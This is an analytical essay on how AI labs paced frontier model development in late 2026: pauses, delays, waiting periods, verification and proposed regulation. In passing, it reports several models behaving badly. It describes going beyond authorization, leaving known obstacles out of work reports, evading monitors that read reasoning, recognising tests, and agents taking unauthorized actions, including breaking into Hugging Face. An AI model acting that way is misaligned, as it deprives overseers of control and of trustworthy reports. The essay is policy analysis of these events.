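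Defenders benefited most from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, which Amodei wrote in June had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic's partners could use the model to look for vulnerabilities for 16 days before GPT-5.5 came out, and for four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which people could eventually run without safeguards. A general release in April would have given attackers access at the same time as defenders, although attackers would still have had to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

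### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra had turned out to be extremely good at hacking, and that OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and the testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether it was safe. OpenAI still began to release it on September 3.

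In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the cancellation to safety and alignment concerns from internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. By November 17, OpenAI had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, so this pause lasted less than eight weeks.

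Google and Anthropic kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and, according to its post *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), opened it to everyone on October 13. Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI* gives the dates of the three models that followed. The table combines these dates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, most of them from Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026).

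| Model | Developer | General release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 13 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November 10 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | November 12 | 51 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17 | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 18 | 61 |

GPT-6.2 Astra did not raise the frontier on this index, because Anthropic had released a higher-scoring model eight days earlier. Without Anthropic's models, OpenAI would have raised the frontier by at most 2 points, since Carbon was already at 60. The models rank differently on other tests. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work.

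Anthropic therefore took the autumn's last frontier step. Its size is hard to establish because Artificial Analysis has changed its index since September, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place. If GPT-6.1 Astra was better than every public model in October, its release would have covered part of that step, so cancelling it made the public's next step larger. But OpenAI cancelled the model because of how it behaved, and a smaller step isn't worth releasing a model that goes beyond its instructions.

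The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, may not be much safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault, though GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on it. GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was the first model OpenAI released with a "High" classification for AI self-improvement capability.

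OpenAI delayed the release by about seven weeks, and the public got a more capable model whose alignment was roughly unchanged. The delay probably improved security around the models, such as the internet restrictions, more than the models' behaviour.

### Anthropic's delay of November 30

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and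 it moved more than 100 technical employees to such work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued, and that smaller research projects went on as before.

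Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The frontier has recently advanced 14 index points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. Progress inside Anthropic may be faster. METR, which examined the company's internal data in the autumn, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

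The public won't notice a delay in pretraining for some time, because a new model must also go through later training stages and testing. Meanwhile, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The postponed releases could affect the public sooner. If Anthropic keeps developing stronger models during the hold, its next release could be a large step for the public, unless OpenAI or Google has released something comparable by then. It is too early to say whether either will, because neither had had time to respond with a new model by early December.

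### What would a waiting period do?

Anthropic's third measure concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build their successors. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The wait gives staff time to study a model before it influences the next one. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

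To see the largest effect such a wait could have, suppose a lab needs 52 days to develop each new model, gains 2 points each time, and cannot start on the next model until it is allowed to use the last one.

| Waiting period | Days between models | Models per year | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 14 days | 66 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 60 days | 112 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 90 days | 142 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

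The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working on their own or with older models during the wait, so the 14-day rule might slow Anthropic very little.

The step is 2 points in every row, so a waiting period limits pace but not step size. It could even make steps larger. If the lab found ways to keep gaining 14 points a year despite a 90-day wait, each model would have to be about 5.4 points better than the last. Staff would have three months to study each model, but the next one would differ from it by more. A lab that wants both time to study each model and small steps would have to limit the size of each advance as well.

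### Did restraint spread?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for employees. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He thinks the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

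In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He doesn't think the exchange is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He also doubts that Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from second place.

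The events of autumn 2026 support Amodei on some practices. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. By early December, OpenAI had announced at least some form of this arrangement, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

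Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) describes how the US government and a group of trusted cyber defenders tested Carbon while Google improved its safeguards. This stage was much shorter than Anthropic's, in which partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. Google unveiled Carbon on October 28, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026), and released it widely 13 days later.

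OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's pause of several weeks to its own incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and let each team return only after it had met set criteria. OpenAI had also just had a serious incident, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so imitation is not the obvious explanation for the two pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

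No other large developer publicly matched Anthropic's November delay in its first few days. In a statement published the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment, according to Tech Trenches. The statement included no capability threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI has also published data on how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time, as a possible measure for pacing the frontier. Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, did not announce a delay.

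So far, the practices that have spread are those that do little to weaken a company's competitive position. A lab can use outside evaluators and give defenders early access while it trains its next model. A delay holds up that training, so it is the practice rivals have the strongest reason to leave to someone else.

### Can anyone check a delay?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it would otherwise have trained one. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed.

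Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even the critical blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the filing shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as an example to others, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in between.

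The 14-day rule is harder to check. Someone would have to know which research jobs used the new model and whether each counted as safety or capability work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be both. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could inspect records of these jobs, but Amodei doesn't say that anyone has been assigned to do this.

A rule for the whole industry would need such checks at every lab. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the companies are therefore far more important for limits on speed than for limits on releases, which everybody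 can observe.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence about what investors thought of the delay.

### Why do the developers want a common rule?

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include people with a large say over their companies' speed, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

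Anthropic had already acted on this concern in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that a company that stopped training while others continued would lose credibility when it talked about risks. In the game-theory models, too, a firm that would gladly slow down with its rivals may still race if it expects them to race.

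In September, Amodei proposed coordination between labs in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to reach agreements with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His November essay outlined legislation for the domestic part. Besides the waiting period, it calls for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

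### Objections to the common rule

If Congress set one waiting period for every frontier lab, the labs wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves. Such an agreement could bring lawsuits, because antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer. Customers or smaller rivals could claim that a joint slowdown kept better and cheaper models off the market. Amodei's September plan therefore included an antitrust waiver.

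Smaller firms fear that a law would protect the companies that asked for it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the incumbents would write rules only they could afford to follow, and that nobody has a plan for keeping the regulator honest. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company about to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic with far less money. The objection is weaker for the waiting period, which holds back a leading lab more than a trailing one because the trailing lab can use models that are already past their wait.

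Because the law would exempt everyone below the frontier, it also would not cover a surprise entrant until that entrant had nearly caught up. It would not cover foreign labs at all. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that, but labs would have to wait again after every model that advanced the frontier. How much of their lead American labs lost would depend on how much Chinese labs slowed down when they had less to learn from.

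Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Researchers at the AI Futures Project warn that regulators don't know how to judge a future model's dangers, so official approval might only make reckless development look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

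Anthropic's lobbying has also made some people doubt that it wants a strong rule. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting became public. Under the draft, the government could have asked a judge to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the November essay very good but said Anthropic should prove its sincerity by supporting a bill that does what the essay describes.

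President Trump has rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's broader call for pacing, but he named no sponsor or bill for the waiting period in November.
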